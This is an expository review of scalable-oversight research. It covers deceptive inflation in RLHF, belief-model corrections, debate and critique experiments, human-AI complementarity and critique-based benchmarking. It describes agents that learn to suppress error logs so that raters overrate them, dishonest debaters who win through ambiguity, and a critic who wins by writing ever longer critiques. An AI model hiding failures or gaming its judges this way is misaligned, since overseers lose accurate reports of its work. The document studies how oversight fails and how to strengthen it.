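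Let s be everything that happened when the system did its task, and let G(s) be its true return, meaning the total value of those events to the rater if the rater could see them all. The rater sees only an observation o and forms a belief B(s′ | o), the probability that s′ is what really happened. The perceived return is the average of the true returns over everything the rater thinks possible:

G_obs(s) = Σ B(s′ | o) · G(s′)

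Lang and colleagues assume that the rater's choices between outputs follow the Bradley–Terry formula, with perceived returns as the scores. Ordinary RLHF treats those choices as if they reflected the true return, G. If each sequence of events always produces the same observation, then even with unlimited comparisons RLHF learns the perceived return, G_obs, and trains the system to maximise it by producing observations that look as good as possible to the rater.

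They show that this goes wrong in at least one of two ways. Let J be a system's average true return and J_obs its average perceived return. The difference J_obs − J equals the average amount by which the rater overestimates the system's work minus the average amount by which the rater underestimates it. Now compare the system that is truly best with the one that RLHF selects, and suppose that neither is also best by the other's standard. The argument takes three steps:

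1. The RLHF system has the higher J_obs and the lower J, so the difference J_obs − J is larger for it.
2. The difference can be larger only if the rater overestimates the RLHF system more than the best system, or underestimates it less, or both.
3. If the overestimate is larger, the system has raised its perceived return partly by giving the rater a better impression than it deserves. If the underestimate is smaller, the system has given up some true return while correcting an unduly bad impression.

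Lang and colleagues call the case with the larger overestimate "deceptive inflation". Their definition requires only that training has favoured behaviour that produces false beliefs, not that the system intends to deceive anyone. They call the case with the smaller underestimate "overjustification", and compare it to a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting describing last week's work in detail. The supervisor leaves better informed, but the two of them have had no time to discuss what to do next.

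### A failed installation

One of their examples concerns an AI agent that installs software through typed commands, and a rater who sees only the resulting log. The agent has installed the drivers for a graphics card and may now try to install CUDA, a package that needs those drivers. It can install CUDA normally, which logs an error if the attempt fails, or it can add an instruction that suppresses error messages. A successful installation produces the same log either way.

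A failed attempt loses 5 points, and hiding the failure adds a penalty of 1 point here. If the log contains no message about CUDA, the rater cannot tell whether the agent stopped after the drivers or hid a failure. The rater's suspicion is the probability they assign to a hidden failure. At 50% suspicion, an empty log has a perceived return of 0.5 × (−6) + 0.5 × 0 = −3.

| What happened after the drivers were in place | Log entry about CUDA | True return | Perceived return at 50% suspicion | Perceived return at 90% suspicion |
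|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent stopped | None | 0 | −3 | −5.4 |
| CUDA failed and the log recorded it | Error | −5 | −5 | −5 |
| CUDA failed and the agent hid the error | None | −6 | −3 | −5.4 |

When the rater suspects a hidden failure with 50% probability, a hidden failure is 1 point worse than a recorded one but looks 2 points better to the rater. RLHF therefore trains the agent to suppress errors whenever it installs CUDA. The rater overestimates each hidden failure by 3 points, which averages 1.5 points per attempt if half of the attempts fail. This overestimation is deceptive inflation. Lang and colleagues measured the same average when they trained a simulated agent on this task.

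Greater suspicion removes the incentive to hide errors. With penalty r, an empty log looks better than a recorded error whenever the suspicion is below 5/(5 + r). When r = 1, this threshold is 83%, so at 90% suspicion an empty log looks worse than a recorded error, and the agent stops hiding errors.

However, the more suspicious rater creates a different problem when the installation succeeds only 10% of the time. The agent should then stop once the drivers are in place, but stopping leaves an empty log, which this rater considers worse than a recorded failure. RLHF therefore trains the agent to attempt an installation that it should have skipped. This effect, called overjustification, makes the agent's work worse even though the rater no longer underestimates it.

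In a second example, the agent may install NumPy, a mathematics package whose installer is normally silent when it succeeds. If the rater is optimistic and assumes that silence means success, RLHF trains the agent to skip the installation. If the rater is pessimistic, the agent learns to turn on long progress messages to prove that the installation worked, even though the rater would rather not read them.

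These agents had only a handful of possible actions, and formulas stood in for the raters. The examples are useful because they isolate a cause, but they do not show how common the behaviour is in chatbots. Lang and colleagues do cite experiments in which language models showed this sort of deceptive behaviour.

### Using the belief in training

If the developer knows what the rater believes, training can search for the true return that would explain the rater's votes given that belief. Lang and colleagues tried this on two versions of each installation example. Ordinary RLHF chose the wrong action in all four cases, while training that accounted for the rater's belief chose the right one in three.

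The remaining failure was the agent that hid errors from the rater with 50% suspicion, where even perfect knowledge of the rater's belief was not enough. A successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent suppressed errors, so the votes can be used to infer only the average value that the rater places on the two kinds of success. A reward function that gives a very high value to success with suppressed errors, and a correspondingly low value to ordinary success, predicts the same votes. An agent trained on that function would still suppress errors. Lang and colleagues call this remaining freedom in the reward function the ambiguity. Their theory also predicted ambiguity in one of the three successful cases, and they attribute that success to luck.

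In the NumPy example, the rater also could not see everything, but the rater's choices in other situations gave enough information to determine the value of a silent success unambiguously. A developer can therefore learn what the rater wants despite limited observation, provided the comparisons include situations in which the relevant events leave different traces.

In practice, the harder problem is obtaining the belief model. Raters differ in their beliefs, and a developer cannot in general infer both how a person chooses and what the person values from choices alone. Approximate knowledge may be enough. Lang and colleagues prove that, where there is no ambiguity, a small error in the assumed belief causes only a small error in the inferred return. The size of the error in the return also depends on how close the problem is to being ambiguous, so the guarantee is weak for nearly ambiguous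 problems.

The rater's belief about the system also has to stay accurate during training. If raters knew exactly how the system tended to behave and reasoned perfectly about it, their overestimates and underestimates would cancel and ordinary RLHF would maximise the true return. But RLHF changes how the system behaves, so a rater whose 50% suspicion was about right for an early version will be too trusting once the agent has learned to hide every failure.

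### Belief models that need not be exact

People notice a few features of a computer's behavior that matter to them, such as whether a program works and whether it is safe, rather than forming beliefs about every command it runs. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) builds its theory from such features. An output's true return depends on the features it has, and its perceived return depends on the features the rater believes it has. The rater attaches the same values to features in both cases.

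They discuss a program that contains a security flaw which the rater does not notice. With some invented numbers, suppose that the rater values a working program at 1 point and a security flaw at −3, and sees three programs:

| Program | What is true | What the rater believes | True return | Perceived return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | Works, no flaw | Works, no flaw | 1 | 1 |
| Q | Works, obvious flaw | Works, flawed | −2 | −2 |
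| R | Works, hidden flaw | Works, no flaw | −2 | 1 |

The rater is indifferent between P and R, so ordinary training would score them equally. A developer with a belief model can use the votes to correct R's score. The rater thought that P and Q differed only in Q's visible flaw, so the 3-point preference for P shows that a flaw lowers the return by 3 points. R also has a flaw, which the rater could not see, so its corrected return is 1 − 3 = −2.

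This works only because the rater noticed a flaw at least once. If all the flaws were hidden, the votes would be consistent with any value for a flaw. Lang and Forré call a belief model complete when the perceived returns determine all the true ones. The method also requires someone or something to know that R contains a flaw, because it can apply the rater's values where the rater lacks information but can't supply that information.

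Since nobody is likely to write down a person's beliefs exactly, Lang and Forré ask how much a developer can get wrong. They represent a belief model by two linear maps. One, Λ, converts the values of features into true returns, and the other, E, converts the same values into perceived returns. A developer's model with maps Λ̂ and Ê covers the rater's real one if there is a linear translation Φ from the rater's features to the developer's such that

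Λ = Λ̂Φ and E = ÊΦ

The developer's features must be able to express everything the rater values and everything the rater believes, though they may include much else. If the covering model is also complete, the developer can use it in place of the real one and recover the correct returns.

To prove this, let v be the rater's true values for the features, and suppose the developer finds values v̂ that reproduce the perceived returns, so that Êv̂ = Ev. By the definition of covering, Ev = ÊΦv, so v̂ and Φv produce the same perceived returns in the developer's model. Because that model is complete, they also produce the same true returns. Hence Λ̂v̂ = Λ̂Φv = Λv, so v̂ gives the correct returns.

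For example, a rater may think only of "security flaws" while the developer's model distinguishes flaws in password handling from flaws in memory use. The translation gives both types the value −3. But the developer needs comparisons in which the rater notices each type, because otherwise the value of one of them can't be determined. A richer model is more likely to cover the rater's beliefs but less likely to be complete with the same data.

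Lang and Forré propose obtaining the features from a foundation model (a large general-purpose model such as those behind chatbots). Such models represent what they process as long lists of numbers, and researchers can often read meaningful features from these by simple linear formulas. The proposal has four steps:

1. Record the foundation model's internal representation of what the AI system really did.
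2. Adapt the foundation model so that its representation reflects what a rater would believe after seeing only the rater's evidence.
3. Fit a linear reward function to the adapted representations, so that it predicts the raters' actual feedback.
4. Apply that reward function to the representations from the first step, and train the system on the results.

In the programming example, the adapted model would represent R as safe, while the original model would represent it as flawed. The developer would use the adapted model's representation to learn how much raters dislike flaws, and the original model's representation to penalize R.

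The proposal avoids having to list a rater's beliefs by hand, but the foundation model must be able to detect the flaw that the rater missed. The adaptation must also introduce the rater's mistakes while leaving the model's representation of everything else intact, so that a reward function means the same thing in the original and adapted models. *Modeling Human Beliefs About AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, the published version of the work, calls the proposal preliminary. A useful first test would check, on tasks with known flaws, whether the inferred reward penalises the flaws that raters missed.

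### The rater as a channel with limited capacity

Belief models describe what a rater gets wrong. A more abstract approach models only how much information about the right answer can pass through the rater. *The Alignment Bottleneck* (Cao, 2025) treats feedback as a two-stage process. The rater first forms an internal judgement, H, of what people truly want, U, and then expresses that judgement as feedback, Y. Information can be lost at both stages, because the rater may not grasp everything that matters, and a vote for A or B expresses only a fraction of what the rater has grasped.

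The unit of information is the bit, which is enough to settle a question with two equally likely answers. Cao defines a channel capacity C, a limit on how many bits about U can reach the learner. It is the smaller of the limits for the two stages. Suppose that there are M equally likely targets that people might want the system to pursue, and that pursuing the wrong one causes a loss of at least L. The average loss is then at least

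L · (1 − (C + 1) / log₂ M)

whenever this expression is positive. It follows from Fano's inequality, a standard result about how often someone must guess wrongly when given too little information. With 1,024 possible targets (log₂ M = 10), a capacity of 4 bits and L = 1, the loss is at least 1 − 5/10, or 50%. With about a million targets (log₂ M = 20), it is at least 75%, and the capacity would have to rise to 9 bits to bring the limit back down to 50%.

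The formula does not include the number of training examples. Cao concludes that adding labels alone cannot overcome the limit, and that more complex goals need feedback with more capacity. The scope of this conclusion is limited, because C has to cover all the feedback the learner has about a given target. Ten votes that express the same internal judgement cannot contain more information about U than that judgement does. Hiring more raters who judge independently raises C, because together they can provide more information than one rater. The limit therefore applies most clearly when the same person is asked repeatedly or when a group shares a misconception.

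Cao also argues that once training has extracted the useful signal, further optimisation will tend to fit patterns in the feedback channel itself, such as a rater's liking for agreement. This would be consistent with reports that chatbots flatter users. The argument is an interpretation of the theory, and Cao did not test it on a trained system.

Capacity measures how much information a vote carries, whether or not the vote is correct, so a consistently wrong rater's votes count in full, as they do in Dawid and Skene's method. In the running example, if the two answers to each question are equally likely to be right, a vote carries 0.71 bits on the questions raters know, none on the guessed ones and 0.28 bits on the misconceived ones. A developer who knows which type each question belongs to gets an average of 0.41 bits per vote, while one who knows only that raters are right 66.5% of the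 time gets 0.08 bits. A correct model of the evaluator would therefore make the same votes about five times as informative.

### Measuring judges with signal detection theory

All these designs need some measurement of the evaluator, and overall accuracy is a crude one because it mixes the ability to tell truth from falsehood with the readiness to say yes. Psychologists separate the two with signal detection theory. Give a judge a set of claims, some true and some false. The hit rate is the share of true claims that the judge accepts, and the false-alarm rate is the share of false claims that the judge accepts. The judge's sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is

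d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

where z converts a percentage into a distance along a normal curve, measured in standard deviations. For example, z(50%) = 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. The theory supposes that each claim strikes the judge as more or less plausible, and that the judge accepts claims above some threshold. True claims seem on average d′ standard deviations more plausible than false ones.

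A judge who accepts 90% of true claims and 60% of false ones is right about (90% + 40%)/2 = 65% of claims in an equal mix. The judge's sensitivity is d′ = 1.28 − 0.25 = 1.03. The judge also leans strongly towards acceptance. The usual measure of this lean, −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)], is zero for a neutral judge and −0.77 here.

A second judge who accepts 65% of true claims and 35% of false ones is also right 65% of the time, but has no lean and a d′ of only 0.77. The first judge could reach about 70% accuracy with no new knowledge by tightening its threshold to neutral. The second is already neutral, so it can improve only by getting better at telling true claims from false ones.

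Accuracy also changes with the mix of claims. If only 20% of the claims were true, the first judge would be right 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 40% = 50% of the time, while the second would still be right 65% of the time. If an AI system began producing plausible falsehoods more often during training, a lenient judge would become less accurate even if the judge's sensitivity stayed the same.

A judge's accuracy also depends on the form of the question. A neutral judge with d′ = 1 is right about 69% of the time when accepting or rejecting single claims. When the same judge sees a true claim and a false one together and has to pick the true one, the theory predicts about 76%, because both claims provide evidence. Accuracy figures for single claims and for preference comparisons are therefore not directly comparable.

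A similar measure, meta-d′, describes how well a judge's confidence tracks the correctness of their decisions. It is the sensitivity that the judge would need, according to the theory, to produce the observed match between confidence and correctness. If meta-d′ equals d′, the judge's confidence reflects all the information behind the decisions. A judge with a d′ of 1 and a meta-d′ of 0.4 can tell true claims from false ones moderately well, but their confidence is a poor guide to which decisions are correct.

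A developer could use a judge's confidence to discard guesses, but confidence is less useful against misconceptions. Suppose that the raters in the running example are as sure of their misconceptions as they are of the answers they know, and feel unsure only when they guess. If the developer keeps only the confident votes, 70 per 100 questions remain, and 51.5 of those are right. Accuracy rises from 66.5% to 73.6%, but all 16 of the wrong votes that come from misconceptions remain.

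An untested proposal would apply these measures to people who judge debates between two AI systems. The judge would rate the truth of each smaller claim and state a confidence level, so a single debate would provide many measurements. A third AI model, trained on records of psychology experiments, would flag claims likely to exploit a known human bias. It is unclear whether such a model could recognise manipulation in free-form argument without also flagging many honest claims. Measuring d′ and meta-d′ would also require debates whose claims somebody has already checked, and a judge who does well on these debates may do worse on questions that nobody can check.

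## The view that the evaluator should be given help

How well an evaluator can tell true from false depends partly on the information available. The annotators who checked data for the Skywork reward models contributed far more when they had search engines and AI assistants than when they saw only the conversation. Researchers in scalable oversight look for ways to let a weaker evaluator reliably judge a stronger AI system, and they want AI to supply much more of what the evaluator lacks.

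Help of this kind can also make majority voting more accurate. In the running example, only 20% of raters pick the right answer on a misconceived question, so adding raters makes the majority more likely to be wrong. If help raised that figure to 60%, a single rater would be right on 8 more questions in every 100. A majority of 25 raters would go from being almost always wrong on the misconceived questions to being right on about 85% of them.

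### Why checking may be easier than producing

Many tasks are easier to check than to do. Finding the prime factors of a large number is hard, for example, but multiplying them together to check is easy. If judging AI systems' work is similar, an evaluator who could not have produced an answer may still be able to grade it. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) found a gap between solving and checking in language models. Models that solved 60% to 74% of a set of programming and logic problems could tell right answers from wrong ones 76% to 91% of the time. Part of the gap arises because random guessing judges half of all answers correctly but almost never solves a programming problem.

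A helper can further reduce how much a judge has to check. If one of the 1,024 small steps behind an answer is wrong, a judge working alone might have to check them all. If a second system points to the faulty step, the judge need check only that one. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) measures this with debate query complexity, the smallest number of bits of a debate's transcript that a judge must inspect to decide correctly, and concludes that very few human judgements can be enough even for complex tasks. In practice, someone must still be able to find the faulty step, and the judge must be able to recognise the fault.

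### Critiques and debates

The simplest form of help is a critique. One model answers, a second model lists what is wrong with the answer, and the evaluator uses both texts to judge it. Elasky and colleagues recount that critiques written by models have helped people find flaws in summaries and computer code, although the critics sometimes invent problems. Larger models write answers that are harder to criticise, but they are also better critics, so it matters which ability grows faster.

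In debate, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018, two equally capable AI systems argue for opposing answers and a judge picks the winner. Training rewards the winner and penalizes the loser. Irving and his colleagues hoped that lying convincingly would be harder than refuting a lie. If so, false claims would lose debates, and training would make them rarer.

People can defeat this scheme, and AI systems might too. AISI's research agenda describes human trials at OpenAI in which dishonest debaters won by using ambiguous words or long arguments whose flaws were hard to find. The proposed remedy for ambiguity is cross-examination, in which a debater questions a copy of the opponent saved earlier in the debate. The opponent then can't redefine a word after seeing where the argument is going.

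In early experiments, people debated questions about long stories in front of human judges, and one or two rounds of debate did not measurably improve the judges' answers. Later experiments hid the story from the judge and let the debaters quote from it. Judges then answered more accurately with debate than with consultancy, in which a single AI system argues for one answer. The advantage shrank when the judge could also read the story. Some of debate's advantage therefore came from supplying evidence the judge could not see. This is useful, but we can learn little from it about whether debate helps a judge who has all the evidence and cannot evaluate it.

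In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested people on little-known scientific and technical topics. About half of them held a false belief about the topic. Reading a debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while hearing from one AI adviser left it about the same (51.3% before and 48.8% after). A debate that just confused everyone would have raised the first group's accuracy to about 50%, so only the rise above 50% is clear evidence that people learned which side was right.

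### When debate helps a weak judge

Elasky and colleagues studied the harder case, in which the judge sees the whole problem. A strong model, the proposer, writes a solution. The same model, acting as a critic, reads the solution and decides whether it agrees. Each then makes two speeches, and a weaker model judges whether the solution is correct. In the comparison condition, called consultancy, the proposer argues for its solution with no critic present. Neither role is assigned a position to defend, so consultancy is not put at a disadvantage by making the proposer argue for answers it would have rejected.

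The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles from the ARC-AGI-2 test, all of which a program can mark. The researchers scored the judges by macro-F1, which is the average of two F1 scores, one for correct solutions and one for incorrect solutions. Each F1 score combines how often the judge is right when it gives that verdict with the share of those solutions it identifies. If 70% of solutions are correct, a judge who approves everything has an accuracy of 70% but a macro-F1 of only 41%, because it identifies none of the incorrect solutions.

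| Debaters and judge | Task | Change in macro-F1 from debate | Correct verdicts that the judge had checked for itself: consultancy | The same: debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, judged by Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 points | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, judged by Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 points | 88% | 91% |
| Opus 4.6, judged by Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 points | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, judged by gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 points (may be chance) | 82% | 31% |
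| Qwen3.5-35B, judged by Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 points (may be chance) | 67% | 53% |

In the three pairings that improved, judges approved wrong solutions 7 to 10 percentage points less often and rejected right ones about as often as before. This kind of improvement is more valuable for training because approving a wrong solution rewards the system for producing it. On the programming problems, replacing the critic with a second independent adviser did not produce as large a gain, so the improvement there came from the criticism, not just from more computation.

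Elasky and colleagues explain the split by two conditions. The critic has to be better than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge has to check the critic's objections instead of just summarising them. Both conditions held in the first three pairings, where the judge's score was within three points of the critic's. Neither held in the last two, where the critic was no better than the judge and the judge did less checking of its own after receiving a critique.

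The explanation is plausible, but five pairings are too few to establish it. The two conditions always held or failed together, so the experiment doesn't show whether one of them would be enough. The first gain in the table also fell to 7.3 points when the judge received simpler instructions. A developer can at least test both conditions on problems with known answers before relying on debate for problems without them.

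Almost all of the benefit came from the critic's first statement. In the pairings that benefited, leaving out the later speeches changed 1% to 6% of the verdicts and made no measurable difference to the score. For grading finished answers, a single independent critique therefore did as well as a full debate and used less compute.

A debate can also change what the system learns to write during training. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained one model to play both Alice, who solves a mathematics problem, and Bob, who criticises the solution. A weaker judge voted eight times on each exchange. If it sided with Alice six times, Alice's reward was 0.75 and Bob's was 0.25. The judge stayed reliable for longer than without Bob, but only because the researchers limited the critiques' length. In early runs without a limit, Bob wrote more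 and more and won almost every time, whether or not the solution was right.

Some judges may do better with a cooperative format than with debate. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two AI advisers work through their disagreement step by step and try to reach a consensus that the judge can check. With one pair of advisers, this format beat debate by 6.3% on average for the weakest judge, while two stronger judges did slightly better with debate.

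### Rater assistance and hybridisation

Google DeepMind researchers distinguish two ways of combining people with machine judges. In rater assistance, an AI system helps a person make the judgement. In hybridisation, the person and the machine make separate judgements, and a rule determines which one to use for each item.

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tried both on 1,918 sentences from Gemini's answers, which raters had to mark as accurate or inaccurate. Their machine judge split each sentence into claims, searched the web, picked out quotations and gave a verdict. It ran 50 times per sentence, with the most common verdict as its answer and the share of runs that agreed as its confidence.

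The machine judge was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 80.6% for a majority vote of several people. But on the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower, it was right only 60.5% of the time, while people were right 71.3% of the time. Giving people those sentences, which make up 14.6% of the total, adds 0.146 × (71.3 − 60.5), or about 1.6 points, for a combined accuracy of 89.3%. The researchers chose the 62% threshold after seeing which values worked best on the same sentences, which makes the result look slightly better than it should. A range of other thresholds also beat the machine alone.

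They then gave raters various parts of the machine's work. Search results and quotations raised individual accuracy on the 280 sentences from 69.3% to 73.3%. Adding the machine's reasoning and verdict produced no reliable gain, in part because raters followed the machine when it was wrong. In a further round, a majority vote of raters with quotations was right on 84.5% of these sentences, which brought the combined accuracy to 91.3%. Some of this improvement may be due to practice, since people from the earlier rounds could take part again. Unassisted raters later improved from 75.1% to 82.7% on the full set, and by then the quotations gave no measurable benefit.

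Hybridisation depends on knowing which judge to trust on each question. Suppose a machine judge in the running example is right 80% of the time on every type of question. If the developer gives raters the questions they know and the machine everything else, the combination is right 47.5 + 40 = 87.5% of the time, better than either alone. If the developer instead uses the raters' verdicts whenever they feel sure, and they are as sure of their misconceptions as of their knowledge, the combination is right 51.5 + 24 = 75.5% of the time, which is worse than using the machine for everything.

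Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) met this difficulty in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, on questions about specialist knowledge, long documents, factual claims and deception. Combining human and machine judgements gave 69.3% accuracy, against 68.9% for the machine alone. People were right and the machine wrong on 8.9% of the items, so passing exactly those items to people would have raised accuracy to nearly 78%. But the machine's confidence was much the same whether it was right or wrong, so it gave little indication of which items to pass on.

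### Proposals that a person can evaluate

An AI system can also help by offering work that is easier to judge. A programmer may reject an excellent rewrite of an entire program because checking it would take all week, and accept a modest change that takes five minutes to read. Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2026), in *Propose to Learn, Learn to Propose*, describe such a person by the formula

P(accept) = 1 / (1 + exp(−κ · (ΔV − ρ · g(d))))

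where ΔV is how much the proposal would improve things by the person's own values, d is how far it departs from the present state, g(d) is the resulting burden of evaluation, ρ is how heavily that burden weighs on this person and κ is how decisively the person responds. In one of their illustrations, the improvement equals the distance, the burden is the distance squared, ρ = 0.5 and κ = 1. The last column below measures how much a single response reveals about ρ.

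| Distance | Improvement | Penalty for difficulty | Chance of acceptance | Information about ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 62% | 0.2 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 50% | 4.0 |
| 3 | 3 | 4.5 | 18% | 12.1 |
| 4 | 4 | 8 | 2% | 4.5 |

Small proposals usually succeed and huge ones predictably fail, so neither reveals much about the person's limits. The most informative proposal here is one the person will probably reject. Zhu and colleagues prove that this holds generally in their model if the burden eventually grows faster than the improvement.

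They built an assistant that considers how each possible response would change its next proposal. When evaluation took simulated users a lot of effort, this assistant reached the user's goal in 51.5% of runs, against 21.5% for one that looked only one step ahead. When evaluation took little effort, the extra planning did not help. The simulated users followed the same formula that the assistant assumed, so the method still needs to be tested with people.

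For oversight, the formula implies that a rejected proposal is not necessarily a bad one. A reward model trained on such responses would score proposals at distance 3 below those at distance 1, even though the person would value the ones at distance 3 more. The formula does not cover cases where a person examines a proposal carefully and still misjudges it.

### Arguments that survive human error

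Debate usually ends in a small question that a person has to answer, and the person may get it wrong. Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, treats the person as an oracle, H, that returns an answer to any question x. Asking H again can deal with random errors. For systematic errors, Irving assumes that H is wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions drawn from some probability distribution μ, and that nobody knows which questions H gets wrong.

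The protocol lets one debater exploit this ignorance:

1. Alice defends a statement and Bob tries to refute it.
2. Bob chooses a rule that marks certain questions. The marked questions may make up at most a fraction ε of the distribution μ.
3. Whenever the debate puts a marked question to the person, Bob may replace the answer with any other.
4. The judge decides the debate on the answers that result.

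The questions the person actually gets wrong are one of the sets Bob could have marked. So if Alice's argument wins whatever Bob marks and writes, it would also win if the person had answered those questions correctly. If the debaters have unlimited ability, Alice can win exactly when some argument survives every such set of errors.

Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely questions and ε is 1%, so that Bob can overwrite ten answers. An argument that depends on a single answer always fails, but one that rests on 25 answers and needs any 13 of them survives, because at least 15 remain. In the running example, where raters are wrong about a third of the time, Bob could overwrite 335 answers, and an argument by simple majority would have to rest on at least 671 of the 1,000 questions. The protocol is therefore practical only where errors are already rare.

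The distribution of questions that ε refers to also matters. A person may be wrong on only 1% of the questions that people normally meet, but trained debaters might steer almost every debate into that 1%. The person would then satisfy the assumption and still be wrong in almost every debate. Measuring ε on the questions that arise in debates avoids this mismatch, and a developer can always observe those questions. However, they may be so strange that nobody has good grounds for assuming people answer them well.

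Bob's rule would be far too long to write down, since it has to cover every possible question. Irving suggests saving a copy of Bob, called Cliff, at the start and asking Cliff about each question as it arises. We can check whether Cliff marks too many questions by sampling them from μ. But Cliff would have to work out much of the strategy before the debate began.

Wei Dai, commenting on the post, asked how anyone could set ε, given that many of the questions have no source of ground truth to compare the person's answers with. Dai also suggested a case in which the protocol looks hopeless. If the debate is about whether one particular computer program ever stops, and ε refers to all programs, then the questions relevant to that program are a tiny fraction of the total, and Bob could overwrite them all.

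Irving offered two ways to set ε. Sometimes a larger team of experts with more time can give better answers, and developers can compare these with ordinary answers to get some idea of ε, if μ is known. Otherwise, developers could raise ε until the protocol starts to prevent useful work and then lower it slightly. Irving conceded that this second option "isn't amazing". It shows how much error the protocol can tolerate while still allowing useful work, but Dai had asked how much error there is. The first option addresses Dai's question, but only where better evaluators exist and do not share the ordinary evaluator's misconceptions. Irving's reply did not discuss the example of the computer program.

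### The case for cognitive science

A single ε also leaves out what psychologists know about when people go wrong. Tired or hurried people make more mistakes, and manipulation tends to push their mistakes in one direction. Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, in *AI alignment is a human problem*, argue that such knowledge belongs at the centre of alignment research, because developers depend on human judgement at every stage, from choosing training data to auditing the finished system. They list five bottlenecks:

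- People's judgements are biased and change with the context.
- Their values differ and conflict.
- Their attention is limited, and so is the amount they can review.
- They reason poorly about what would have happened otherwise.
- They cannot verify work beyond their expertise.

AISI's agenda proposes experiments on these concerns. One would test whether people can learn how long to spend on each judgement, since very easy and hopelessly hard ones both deserve little time. Another would test whether questioning the AI system helps people judge it, and which questions work best. AISI also proposes weighting ratings by confidence. A developer could give less weight to the choices a rater feels unsure about, or less weight overall to raters whose confidence is a poor guide to their accuracy.

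Carro and colleagues' experiment provides some early evidence on the weighting. After people had read a debate, a majority vote was right 62.5% of the time and a confidence-weighted vote 65.3%. The weighted vote had led by the same margin before the debate, so weighting added a small, steady gain and the debate accounted for the rest of the improvement. Discussion among the judges after the debate did not improve accuracy. Keeping only judgements made with at least 85% confidence raised individual accuracy from 61.3% to 75.0%, but discarded almost three quarters of the judgements. Confidence was informative in this experiment, but weighting would give more influence to raters who are sure of a misconception, like those in the running example.

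## The view that grading should not need an evaluator who knows the answer

Evaluators who receive help still have to decide which answer is right, but some researchers want grading methods that work even when nobody can. These methods require someone to know something easier, such as whether one step of a proof is valid or whether a formal statement means what people take it to mean. An evaluator may not know this either, so each method should be judged by what it still requires someone to know.

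### When nobody can check a whole answer

Marro, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension*, describe a "post-comprehension regime", in which ordinary benchmarks can no longer measure significant progress in the best models. At least one of four conditions holds there:

- People cannot reliably write questions that are hard enough for the models.
- People cannot verify a proposed reference answer, so there is no answer key.
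- People cannot judge a whole answer.
- People cannot tell a hard question from an ambiguous or impossible one.

Like debate, Marro and colleagues' proposal relies on critics to point out a flaw that somebody can check by reading a small part of the answer. They call the evidence of such a flaw a witness. It might be a counterexample to a lemma, a test case that a program fails, or a contradiction between two lines. The method suits fields where wrong answers generally have witnesses, such as mathematics and programming, but not matters of taste.

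The person in this scheme is a bounded verifier, who has limited time and judges only whether a particular claim of error is correct. An answer is "critique-resilient" if no critic points out a flaw that the verifier confirms within that time. This is weaker than correctness, and it depends on who the critics are, who the verifier is and how much time they have.

### The protocol

Each round involves two models, a benchmarker that sets the question and an answerer that tries to solve it.

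1. The benchmarker writes a question and its own answer.
2. All the other models look for faults in the question and in that answer. A single confirmed fault removes the question, so a benchmarker cannot win by asking something impossible or something it cannot answer itself.
3. The answerer responds. If it gives up, the benchmarker wins.
4. The benchmarker either accepts the response, in which case the answerer wins, or submits a critique with a witness.
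5. The two models debate the critique for up to five turns each, and the models not involved in the round vote on it. A unanimous vote stands. Otherwise, people decide.
6. The benchmarker wins if the critique holds, and the answerer wins if it fails. If people cannot reach a verdict, the round does not count.

A critique may claim that the answer is wrong, or that it omits too much for anyone to check it within the budget. Without the second kind, a model could hide its errors by writing answers that nobody can follow.

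Marro and colleagues turn the results into a ranking with a version of the Bradley–Terry formula. The chance that answerer b wins on question i by benchmarker a is

1 / (1 + exp(−(β_b − α_a − δ_i)))

where β_b is the answerer's strength, α_a is the benchmarker's strength and δ_i is how much harder the question is than that benchmarker's usual ones. If β_b − α_a = 1, the answerer wins 73% of the time on a typical question and 50% of the time on one with δ_i = 1. Nobody has to label the questions by difficulty, because the model infers it from which answerers fail.

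The benchmarker's strength combines skill at writing hard questions with skill at finding errors. Marro and colleagues considered separating the two but found that they could not do so from the results. When an answer survives critique, the question may have been easy or the critic may have missed a mistake. A wrong answer that nobody catches therefore raises the answerer's score, just as a right one does.

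### What the experiment found

Eight models, ranging from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.2, each wrote one question in each of 44 fields of mathematics. The other seven models attempted every question, which gave 2,464 question-answerer pairs. Removing faulty questions left 1,897 pairs. The answerers won 1,226 of these and the benchmarkers won 671. People with advanced degrees in mathematics or computer science had to rule on only 61 claims in the main experiment.

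When Marro and colleagues fitted the scores to some of the questions, the scores predicted 92.2% of the outcomes on the others. Always predicting that the answerer would succeed would have been right 64.6% of the time. The ranking of answerers also correlated with the models' rankings on three mathematics competitions, with coefficients of 0.82 to 0.85.

That correlation is less impressive than it looks, because four of the models score above 80% on all three competitions and the other four score below 30%. A ranking that separated these two groups but ordered the models within each group at random would reach a correlation of 0.76 on average. The experiment therefore gives good evidence that the protocol separates strong models from weak ones, but little evidence that it ranks the strongest models correctly, which is what people would need it for in a post-comprehension regime.

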